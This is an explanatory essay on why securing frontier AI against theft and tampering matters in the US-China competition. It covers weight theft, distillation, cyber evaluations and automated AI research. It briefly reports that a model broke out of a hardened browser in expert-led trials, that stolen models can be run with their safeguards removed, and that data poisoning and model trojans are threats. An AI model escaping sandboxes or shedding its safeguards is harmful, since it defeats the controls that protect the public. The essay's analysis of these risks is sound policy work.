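# Why securing AI systems against national security threats is part of the strategic competition over advanced AI

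## What is the argument, and what does it say needs protecting?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, work on scientific problems and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build them, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, with Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI some months behind. Many officials, researchers and AI companies argue that these models may become critical to national power, and that protecting them from theft and tampering is therefore part of the competition between states.

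In the United States, the view has support in both parties. In the spring of 2026, two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, wrote to nine AI companies to ask how they guard against Chinese espionage. In the letters, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published, they called such protection "of paramount importance". Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat the security of AI companies as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision. Officials in Beijing have been thinking similarly. According to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's best models. One idea under discussion was to class the theft of proprietary AI as a national security offence. The talks had produced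 no decision when Reuters reported on them.

### The premises

Few supporters write the argument out in full. Reduced to its steps, it runs like this:

1. Frontier AI may become critical to national security.
2. Much of the advantage it gives lies in things that an intruder can copy or damage.
3. Capable actors want those things and can reach them.
4. Their loss would erase a lead over a rival, or arm a dangerous group that could not have built such a system itself.

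Security is therefore part of the strategic competition over AI.

The opening premise uses "may" because it is a forecast. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she noted that the heads of the leading companies expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields, within two to five years. She allowed that the dates may be too optimistic, but thought that AI of this level would transform the international order whenever it comes. A more immediate sign came in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened the security of encryption. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports both the warning and US authorities'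 statement that the risk is neither immediate nor widespread.

There is plenty of evidence that rivals want what the AI companies have. Kelley's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA complained of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The copier gets those outputs by sending questions to a model that the company sells, so the warning is stronger evidence that rivals want the technology than that they can break in. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) cites a Financial Times finding that outside assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five security levels drawn up by the research organisation RAND, which is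 not enough to stop a highly capable state. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026), Lohn told a US congressional commission that the Chinese Communist Party appears to treat hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology, alongside buying compiled data from vendors and siphoning off data in transit.

The "lead" in the last premise means the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability through its own work. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones across dozens of tests. That figure measures a gap in scores, which can differ from the lead as defined here. If Chinese developers owe some of their progress to distillation or theft, the lead would be longer than six months, and nobody outside those developers knows by how much.

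### Two reasons in one argument

The "or" in the last premise joins two worries that most writers treat as one. The first is that a rival state will catch up. The second is that a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or help with designing a weapon, will reach people who should not have it. This second worry would remain even if the United States had no rival.

Losing a lead over rival states and arming criminals or terrorists are separate risks. If a Chinese intelligence service secretly copies an American model and keeps the copy to itself, the American lead shrinks, but no criminal or terrorist is better armed than before. If a ransomware gang steals a year-old model, no state gains ground on any other, but the gang can run the model without its safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with dangerous requests.

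Capabilities can also spread without theft. 80,000 Hours explains that most Chinese developers publish their best models as open-weight models, which anyone can download. On this account, people should expect any capability they fear in the strongest American system today to appear in a Chinese one about six months later. If so, even perfect security at American AI companies would only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, unless Chinese firms stopped publishing. The delay may still be useful, because defenders can use those months to fix the weaknesses that the new models find.

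The two reasons also involve different adversaries. The United States and China are competing to lead in AI, but neither has an obvious interest in a criminal gang having either country's best model.

### Four assets, and a file that nobody misses

Toner divides what an AI company has to protect into its models and the three inputs used to make them: algorithms, data and hardware.

The first thing that needs protecting is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Toner estimates that the file for a leading model is perhaps several terabytes and calls its removal "non-trivial but possible". By comparison, hackers who broke into Mercor, a supplier of training data to American AI companies, in the spring of 2026 took four terabytes. A thief who gets the weights doesn't need the specialist team, the months of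 research or the training budget, which Toner puts at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. ProtoThema gives a figure in the billions, but that includes computing infrastructure and staff. The thief can also modify the model or build on it.

Algorithmic insights, which Toner calls algorithmic secrets, are unpublished methods and know-how, such as the design of a model, the sequence of steps in its training, or an idea that nobody else has tried. They are often so small that a single sentence in an internal chat may reveal one, and researchers legally take many of them along when they change employers. This makes algorithmic insights the hardest of the assets to protect, and the one for which theft is hardest to distinguish from the ordinary movement of workers between employers.

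Training data ranges from trillions of words of scraped text to carefully written examples and large collections of ratings that compare one answer with another. Distillation matters most here. A developer can query a rival's model at scale to generate data for training its own, which lets it speed up or skip part of the work. Toner insists that this is not the same as stealing a whole model.

The sensitive hardware secrets are chip designs. These are of limited use to a thief without access to leading-edge chip production, most of which belongs to one Taiwanese company, TSMC.

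Thieves therefore need very different resources to use what they steal. To use a chip design, a thief needs one of the most advanced factories in the world. To use a training method, a thief needs engineers and a great deal of compute, meaning chips and time on them. To use a model's weights, a thief needs only enough chips to run the model. A state might profit from any of the four, but a criminal group that can't afford to train models could do very little with a better training method. Of the four, only the weights of a finished model are useful to both, which is one reason discussions of AI security keep returning to them.

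An AI model is also an unusual strategic asset because it is a finished product stored as a file. A navy would notice if a warship went missing, and an enemy who stole the blueprints would still need a shipyard, steel and several years to build one. A factory depends on machines and on workers who know how to run them. Copying a model leaves the owner's copy working as before, so the company may not learn of the theft until the stolen copy turns up somewhere else, if it ever does. Even if a government discovers the theft, it cannot usefully recover the file because it has no way of knowing how many other copies exist.

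Theft is only one way for security to fail. Security engineers distinguish three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or copy a system and its secrets. Integrity means that nobody has secretly altered the system its developers built. Availability means that it works when its owners need it. Most of the public argument concerns confidentiality, but IAPS (2025), a submission to the US government by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also lists data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) and model trojans (concealed behaviour planted inside it) as key threats alongside model theft. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from 2025, says the American lead depends on protection from "theft and sabotage". Its main concern is the models that companies use internally before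 release, or never release at all. These are the most capable systems at any moment, and the government may know little about them. The piece raises the possibility that Chinese hackers could come to know more about them than American national security leaders do.

### From fission research to AI companies

The argument is older than AI. In January 1939 physicists in New York learned of the discovery of uranium fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, saw that if each fission released more than one neutron, the reaction could sustain itself. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a competing group in Paris, and gave both of the argument's reasons for concern in one sentence, warning that this might lead to bombs "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments".

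In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if the neutrons turned out to exist. His letter to Joliot at the time was more tentative. In it he described a discussion that had reached no definite conclusion and promised a cable if anything came of it. No cable arrived for weeks, and the French published.

Under the plan proposed at the end of March, physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would hold back printing, and manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes the objections. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered Szilard's first approach with "Nuts!" and held that publication was basic to scientific morality, though he agreed to abide by a majority.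 Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb would work and thought that important results would reach military experts anyway. The French found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing credit and funding to those who broke it. Joliot cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, then wrote that he accepted the principle, so long as every laboratory able to work on the question took part. The physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only more than a year later.

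The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body set up by Congress, made a version of this argument in its 2021 final report. NSCAI's *Chapter 1* warns that AI is emboldening state and non-state adversaries. NSCAI's *Chapter 14*, on technology protection, says that out-innovating competitors must remain the dominant part of any strategy, but that as the American lead narrows, the country must also reconsider how it protects its ideas, hardware and companies from state-directed theft.

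Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument forcefully in 2024 in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wanted model weights and algorithmic secrets protected, and accused AI companies of guarding them like ordinary start-ups. He gave two reasons for concern: China could use a stolen model to wipe out the American lead, and terrorists or rogue states could use one with its safety layers removed. He also cited Leo Szilard's secrecy about nuclear research as a precedent. In his account, Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi in 1940 to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor, a German physicist got the same measurement wrong, and the German project turned to heavy water and failed.

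That argument relies heavily on one unpublished number. Weart lists the carbon finding among the secrets that stayed unpublished, but he introduces the list by saying that no single discovery showed how to build a bomb. The situations also differ because Szilard had to persuade scientists to stop publishing, whereas the leading American AI companies had largely stopped for commercial reasons by the time Aschenbrenner wrote. Their difficulty is keeping secret what they have chosen not to publish.

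The two reasons can concern very different problems, as a letter of August 2026 shows. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to the Commerce Secretary about gaps in how the US government assesses the safety of Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack*, 2026). Better security at American companies would not close those gaps.

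### A modest claim and a strong one

People who agree that security is part of the competition can mean quite different things. The modest claim is that security is one of several parts. NSCAI held a mild form of this view and put innovation first. Toner goes somewhat further and calls the security of critical AI secrets "as core to U.S. competitiveness as rapid innovation", arguing that a country cannot lead if its adversaries have easy access to its best technology.

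The strong version of the argument is that security decides who wins the competition. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that "basically nothing else we do" on national competition or AI safety would matter unless AI companies fixed their security soon.

The modest claim holds if the secrets are worth something to a rival and protection reduces the loss without imposing too great a burden. The strong claim is much harder to establish. It requires that AI be close to decisive in military competition, that stolen secrets be enough to close the gap, and that the rival have no other good way of closing it. Toner's testimony counts against the last condition. She thinks it unlikely that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers are so close behind, describes their scientists as genuinely innovative, and warns against basing policy on the assumption that theft alone explains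 their progress.

Aschenbrenner expected the key breakthroughs towards artificial general intelligence to leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by the middle of 2026 at the latest. Chinese models were still about six months behind at the end of that year. A gap that small is consistent with large-scale leakage, but equally consistent with good Chinese research helped by distillation and by what others publish, and public evidence does not show how much each contributed. Aschenbrenner also conceded that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's best-known model when he wrote, would not do much for China without the recipe behind it, but he feared the theft of future models that could automate AI research. Toner's recommendation is conditional: *if* it is vitally important that American companies develop the world's most advanced AI, then the country should protect them against every kind of theft.

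## Could frontier AI decide which states are ahead?

Toner's advice applies only if it matters a great deal which country builds the most advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a RAND paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd (2025), describes two ways it could matter. First, AI might produce a "wonder weapon", a capability that gives its first owner a sudden and decisive military edge. The paper's main example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate in kind. Second, AI might slowly change the things that make a country powerful, such as its economic productivity and the way its armed forces fight.

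Mitre and Predd think history offers few examples of wonder weapons. Nuclear weapons are one, but armed forces have usually gained more from adopting a technology well than from having it first. This matters for security because a thief who copies a wonder weapon gets most of its advantage, but can't steal an economy's ability to use AI well.

Frontier AI might put a state ahead through cyber operations, military and intelligence work, or faster AI research. The public evidence is much better for cyber operations than for the other two.

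### Cyber operations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the test, in which a model starts with access to the network and then attacks it alone. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

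In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulated network, which included industrial equipment and which no model had solved before. These gains came from a newer version of the same model, so a government that tests only new releases could miss a large improvement.

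AISI also estimates the length of the longest task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Between late 2024 and February 2026, that length doubled about every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimate for the newest models is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the models solved nearly all of them.

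The Last Ones was an easy target because nobody was defending the network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had built a route through it. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access.

OpenAI made a bolder claim in September. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

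- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach this level. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that training data had contaminated the result, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on those, Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. In trials led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer underneath. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with stronger protections against misuse, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduces.

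A company's rating of its own product needs outside checking, even when the rating has required it to delay a release. The security firm Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 tasks on real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither model solved a task in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

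AISI got a stronger result with Zero Energy, a simulated company it had spent five months building, with much better protection and no planted route. Experts at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete path to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and AISI had expected no public model to get through in 2026. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two had. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its own, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

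Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run by the newer model took about 15 hours and cost $168. Even a well-funded intelligence service has a limited number of skilled people, and at that price it could attack many more targets than its staff could handle.

The test, however, omitted some defences that a real attacker might face. AISI had disabled OpenAI's safeguards and a standard Windows protection. The network had no security team, and a mistake in its setup gave the models easier access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the newest models could probably break into some British organisations unaided. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest'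 UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

### How long a cyber lead lasts

These results show that frontier AI helps attackers. It can put one state ahead of another only if the other lacks access to it long enough for the first to benefit.

That period may be short. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, three months after the first American model did. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models. It averaged 17 steps, compared with their 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting known browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious result, which was being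 able to run arbitrary code. The best American models achieved this on an average of 20 tasks.

The gap in hacking ability appears larger than the gap in general ability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought Kimi K3 typically matched or trailed the leading American models on standard tests, though he noticed some brittleness (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). A government that judged its lead by general test scores could therefore underestimate its lead in hacking.

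AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models AISI had tested 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI warned that this did not show whether open-weight developers could also match April's large jumps. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Zero Energy performance during 2027.

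A state could still do a lot in six months. Once the owner repairs a previously unknown flaw, attacks that depend on it stop working, but spies keep any documents they have already stolen through it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's case for keeping democracies ahead in AI, describes a hypothetical scenario in which a Chinese developer reached the level of Mythos Preview first. In that scenario, the Chinese Communist Party could have used the developer's model against American infrastructure before American defenders had anything similar.

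Defenders can use the same months to fix flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and says that the developers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. How much of that improvement was due to the model is less clear. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) analysed about fifteen tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was mixed, since Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with that much money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used software tool that other AI tools had already checked.

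Repairing flaws can also help attackers. Lohn told the congressional commission that attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw, then attack everyone who has not yet installed it. Installation can take a long time because some systems cannot easily be shut down for an update. Lohn feared that an American lead in finding flaws "could inadvertently hand a deluge of intrusion tools to our adversaries".

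The tests support the claim that a state with the best model could spy more widely and more cheaply for some months. They don't show that it could carry out the disabling attack that Mitre and Predd imagine, which would require breaking into many defended networks at about the same time and keeping the victim from recovering.

### Military and intelligence use

Real operations show what AI has contributed so far, though most public accounts come from companies with a commercial interest. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese group had used its models for espionage. Lohn describes how the attacker linked about twenty AI models, each with its own task, and used them against real organisations. The techniques were ordinary, but the models added persistence. Defenders usually rely on several imperfect layers of protection and expect that an intruder will not get through all of them, but an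 AI system that keeps probing can find the holes in each.

The attackers in this case used an American company's models, so they did not need a Chinese frontier model or a stolen model. A state can get some of the benefit of a rival's best AI by posing as a customer, unless the provider notices.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an unnamed Asian country. Booz Allen is a large American defence contractor and recommends more spending in its own line of business, so this is a lead to investigate more than a finding. In April, Lohn judged that any large boost to Chinese hacking was still "more hypothetical than realized".

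Governments are also using frontier models for defence. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, describes how Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre is testing them as a way to protect public bodies.

Anthropic says that the Chinese army has deployed DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. If this is right, the army has found uses for open-weight models that are less capable than the best American ones. But procurement shows what an army wants and is poor evidence of how well the equipment works in a war.

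Anthropic argues that when a model gains a new skill in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls it could field that skill "in weeks, not years". This is plausible for software flaws, because the model does most of the work itself and a small team can direct it. Targeting and swarms also depend on drones, sensors, secure communications and commanders who trust the system, none of which a better model would supply.

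Mitre and Predd suggest that advanced AI could upset the balance between forces that hide and forces that search, between precise weapons and numerous ones, and between central and local command. If so, an army that reorganises to use AI may do better than one whose country has the best model.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest argument that a small lead could become decisive is about AI research itself. It goes like this:

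1. A developer's best model takes over part of the work of AI research, starting with writing code and running experiments and perhaps later choosing which experiments to run.
2. The research goes faster, so the next model arrives sooner.
3. The next model is a better researcher and speeds up the work again.
4. A rival some months behind goes through the same process later, so the difference in capability between the two grows as both accelerate.

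For example, suppose two countries are six months apart and a measure of AI capability doubles every year. The leader then scores about 1.4 times as high as the follower. If automated research shortens the doubling time to two months in both countries, the leader scores eight times as high, even though the follower is still only six months behind.

The delay itself can grow only if the leader has something the follower lacks. Anthropic thinks this is compute. More chips allow more experiments, experiments lead to better algorithms, and better models can then run more of the experiments. It cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic believes the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington tightens its limits on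 selling chips to China and stops distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with the Chinese companies that those limits would hold back.

The acceleration might also stop. Each improvement makes the automated researchers more productive, but the next one may be harder to find. If an improvement raises their productivity by 10 per cent and the next requires 5 per cent more work, the next will take less time to find. If it requires 15 per cent more, it will take longer, and progress will slow unless the developer adds people or chips.

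There is good evidence that AI is doing more of the research. In an index published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from below 1 per cent in February. Anthropic measured this itself and used its own models to rate the work.

The evidence that research has become much faster is weaker. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace, and Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) judge that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would take 74 per cent of the original time, which makes research only about a third faster. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. This calculation is simplified, since AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have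 done, but it shows why AI's share of the work can rise quickly without research speeding up as quickly.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the wider evidence after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called for an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research. It found the signs of automation impressive. In one AI safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given similar time. Benchmarks conflicted on whether AI progress was accelerating. Anthropic's suggested that the Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

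Forecasts also differ. IFP cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that point to full automation by 2028. It also cites a simple model by METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems, in which AI does over 99 per cent of the tasks by 2032. IFP adds that full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress. Developers could run short of data, or the skills AI learns on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

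The compounding argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that runaway progress has begun. If it did begin, theft would matter more, because a stolen model able to do AI research could let a follower speed up its own research too. If progress later levelled off, the follower would reach the same level some months after the leader. The lead would then have lasting effects only if the leader had used it to do something the follower could not undo.

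### The case for spreading AI over being first

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he looks at how earlier industrial revolutions changed the ranking of the leading economies. He argues that with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, the advantage goes to the country that spreads them most widely through its economy. Many other scholars think a country rises by dominating the most important new industries.

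In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised production through its industries. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because it dominated consumer electronics and important parts of the chip industry. Japan never did, and Ding attributes this to American businesses adopting computers more widely. He emphasises the number of ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to everyday work. If AI follows this pattern, a six-month lead in the best model will make little difference to a contest that lasts decades.

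In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption takes so long because people and organisations change how they work more slowly than developers improve AI methods or build useful products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to rethink how they laid out buildings and organised work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits on AI adoption, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

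Lohn applies the objection to the present rivalry, in which he thinks the United States and China are running different races. American companies want the most capable systems regardless of cost, because they hope AI will eventually improve itself and give them a runaway advantage. China is trying to reach as many users as possible by offering free models that are good enough for many purposes. These models take customers from American companies and weaken the influence the United States would have as the world's main supplier. Even large American companies use Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to an AI company.

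Low prices help Chinese models attract customers. AISI estimated that one long cyber test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and a little over $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both Chinese models. V4-Pro was also the weakest of the three on that test, but many customers do not need the most capable model.

Lohn also points to Beijing's behavior. It blocks American AI services, and in April 2026 the US Commerce Secretary told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell. A government that expected the best model to settle the contest within a few years might be more willing to accept American technology. But Lohn also suggests that Beijing may fear that Washington could cut off the supply in a crisis, or that American models contain hidden triggers, and either fear would make sense even if Beijing thought frontier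 AI was decisive.

The two races partly overlap. Chinese companies are also trying to build more capable models, and Anthropic says they are starting to keep their best ones private. Reuters has also reported talks in Beijing about limiting foreign access, which fit poorly with a policy aimed only at reach.

Ding's history is also about the rise of whole economies over decades, which is not the only way AI could matter. An intelligence service that uses a model to break into networks needs only a small team and some chips, and does not have to wait for factories and hospitals to change how they work. AI research is similar, because the company that has to adopt the new tool is the one that built it, and Anthropic's index suggests that such a company can change a lot in six months. The case for diffusion is therefore weaker for hacking and AI research than for the economy and most of what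 armies do.

Anthropic accepts part of the objection. It considers the capability of the best models the most important part of the competition, but says China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster and selling them more widely. It also rejects the idea that there is a point at which one side wins for good.

### Where exclusive possession pays

Keeping a model exclusive mostly hurts the economy, because a company that withholds its best model earns nothing from it and the country's businesses cannot use it. In the competition to have models widely used, China gains influence by giving its models away. A country can still benefit from having the better product, but it does so by selling it.

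In ordinary military work, a state gains a modest advantage from being the only one with a particular AI system. An army would prefer that its enemy did not have the same targeting software, but the drones and training that make the software useful are much harder to copy than the software itself.

In cyber operations, a state that alone has the best model can find flaws that its rivals do not know about, then exploit or repair them. It loses this advantage once its rivals have an equally good model and can find the same flaws. Based on AISI's figures, that may take well under a year.

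Exclusive access to a model would be most valuable in AI research, if the feedback from AI improving AI becomes strong enough to sustain itself. A developer would then have good reason to keep its best model for internal use, because each month of sole possession would add to its advantage. IFP worries that this could open a wide gap between the models a company uses and those everyone else can buy. The company would hold the advantage at first, and its government would be ahead only if the company shared the model or the government could compel it to.

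## What would a rival state gain by stealing a model or a method?

A stolen model and a stolen method would help a rival in different ways, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND paper by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026). A thief who copies a frontier model's weights has a working system as soon as the copy is complete. A stolen algorithmic insight can't be run, but it improves the next model the thief builds and the ones after that, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the advantage "generative".

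One example of a valuable method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. A state that stole this technique before its inventors published it could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful, though the theft alone would not have given it a new chatbot.

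Stolen weights don't include any improvements the owner makes after the theft. Stolen insights stay useful for longer, but the thief has to build a model with them. A state that lacks the compute, data or engineers to do that could still sell the insight to one that has them, or use it to fix a particular weakness in its own models. The two kinds of theft overlap because weights reveal some of the methods that produced them.

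Lohn gives two further reasons why a state might want to break into an AI company. When he testified in April 2026, Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public, so China would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of flaws that their models have found in other people's software. A spy who copied such a list could use it without having the model, though each flaw becomes less useful as people install the fix.

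### How long a secret stays valuable

Two properties largely determine what an insight is worth to a thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them shelf life and transferability.

An insight's shelf life is how long it gives its holder an advantage. It can end when a better technique replaces the insight or when someone else discovers it. Shelf lives range from a few weeks to years.

Transferability is how easily an insight can be used outside the system it was developed for. A way to get more out of one type of chip may be of little use to a developer with another type. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is highly transferable because it works for text, images and much else, and its central idea is short enough to explain in a conversation.

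Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, show how quickly a secret method can lose its value. OpenAI introduced the first ones in September 2024 and kept its training method private. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a competitive model, R1, and described how it was trained. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may not have discovered the method fully independently. But anyone who used OpenAI's product could see that the approach worked, and that alone gave other researchers a direction to pursue. A training technique could stay secret much longer if the finished model showed no visible sign of it.

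### A worked example for model weights

A simple calculation shows how much a single theft of weights might be worth. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, rounded here to 15 for easier arithmetic.

Suppose the leader's best model scores 160 and a rival is six months behind, at 152.5. The rival steals the leader's model and uses it, but can't improve it. Each country's own research continues to add 15 points a year.

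| Months after the theft | Leader's best model | Stolen model | Rival's own best model | Gain from the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 160 | 152.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 163.75 | 160 | 156.25 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 167.5 | 160 | 160 | 0 |

The theft closes the gap at once, but the gain then shrinks by 1.25 points a month. After six months the rival has its own model that is as good as the stolen one, and it is again six months behind the leader.

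A larger lead makes theft much more attractive. A rival twelve months behind would gain 15 points at first, and the gain would take twelve months to disappear. The gain would be twice as large and last twice as long as with a six-month gap, so the total benefit would be four times as great. A rival could also steal repeatedly, and one successful theft every three months would keep it an average of six weeks behind.

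The result also changes if the rival can build on the stolen model. If it kept improving the copy by 15 points a year, it would stay level with the leader, and a single theft would have closed the gap permanently. It is uncertain how close a real thief could come to this, but recent changes in how developers train models probably help. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute. The share for post-training, which improves a model after it has learned from its main body of text, would rise from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent in late 2026, while the share for the earlier stage, pre-training, would fall from 67 per cent to 7 per cent. A thief could keep the stolen result of pre-training and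 do more post-training itself, so it could do more of the usual work of improving a model than it could have in 2024.

### A stolen model that does research

The six-month limit also fails if the stolen model speeds up the rival's research. Suppose any model scoring 160 or more doubles the pace of AI research for a developer with enough chips to use it fully.

Without a theft, the leader would gain 15 points over the next six months and the rival 7.5, so the gap would grow from 7.5 points to 15. If the rival steals the model, its own research also doubles in speed. Even if it can't improve the stolen model directly, its own best model goes from 152.5 to 167.5 in those six months, rather than to 160.

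The theft is therefore still worth 7.5 points at the stage when it had become worthless in the earlier example. The gain is also permanent, because the rival would work at double speed from then on with or without the theft, so it keeps its head start. It is still behind the leader, but by half as much as it would have been without the theft.

Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of a model that can automate AI research. He argues in *Situational Awareness* that it would wipe out any American lead, even if China had been far behind. But the rival would also need enough compute. With a quarter of the leader's compute, it could run fewer of the same automated researchers and test fewer of their ideas. As discussed in the previous section, nobody has yet shown that research is accelerating in this way. If it does, the value of stolen weights could jump within a few months without the weights becoming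 any harder to steal.

### Is China really six months behind?

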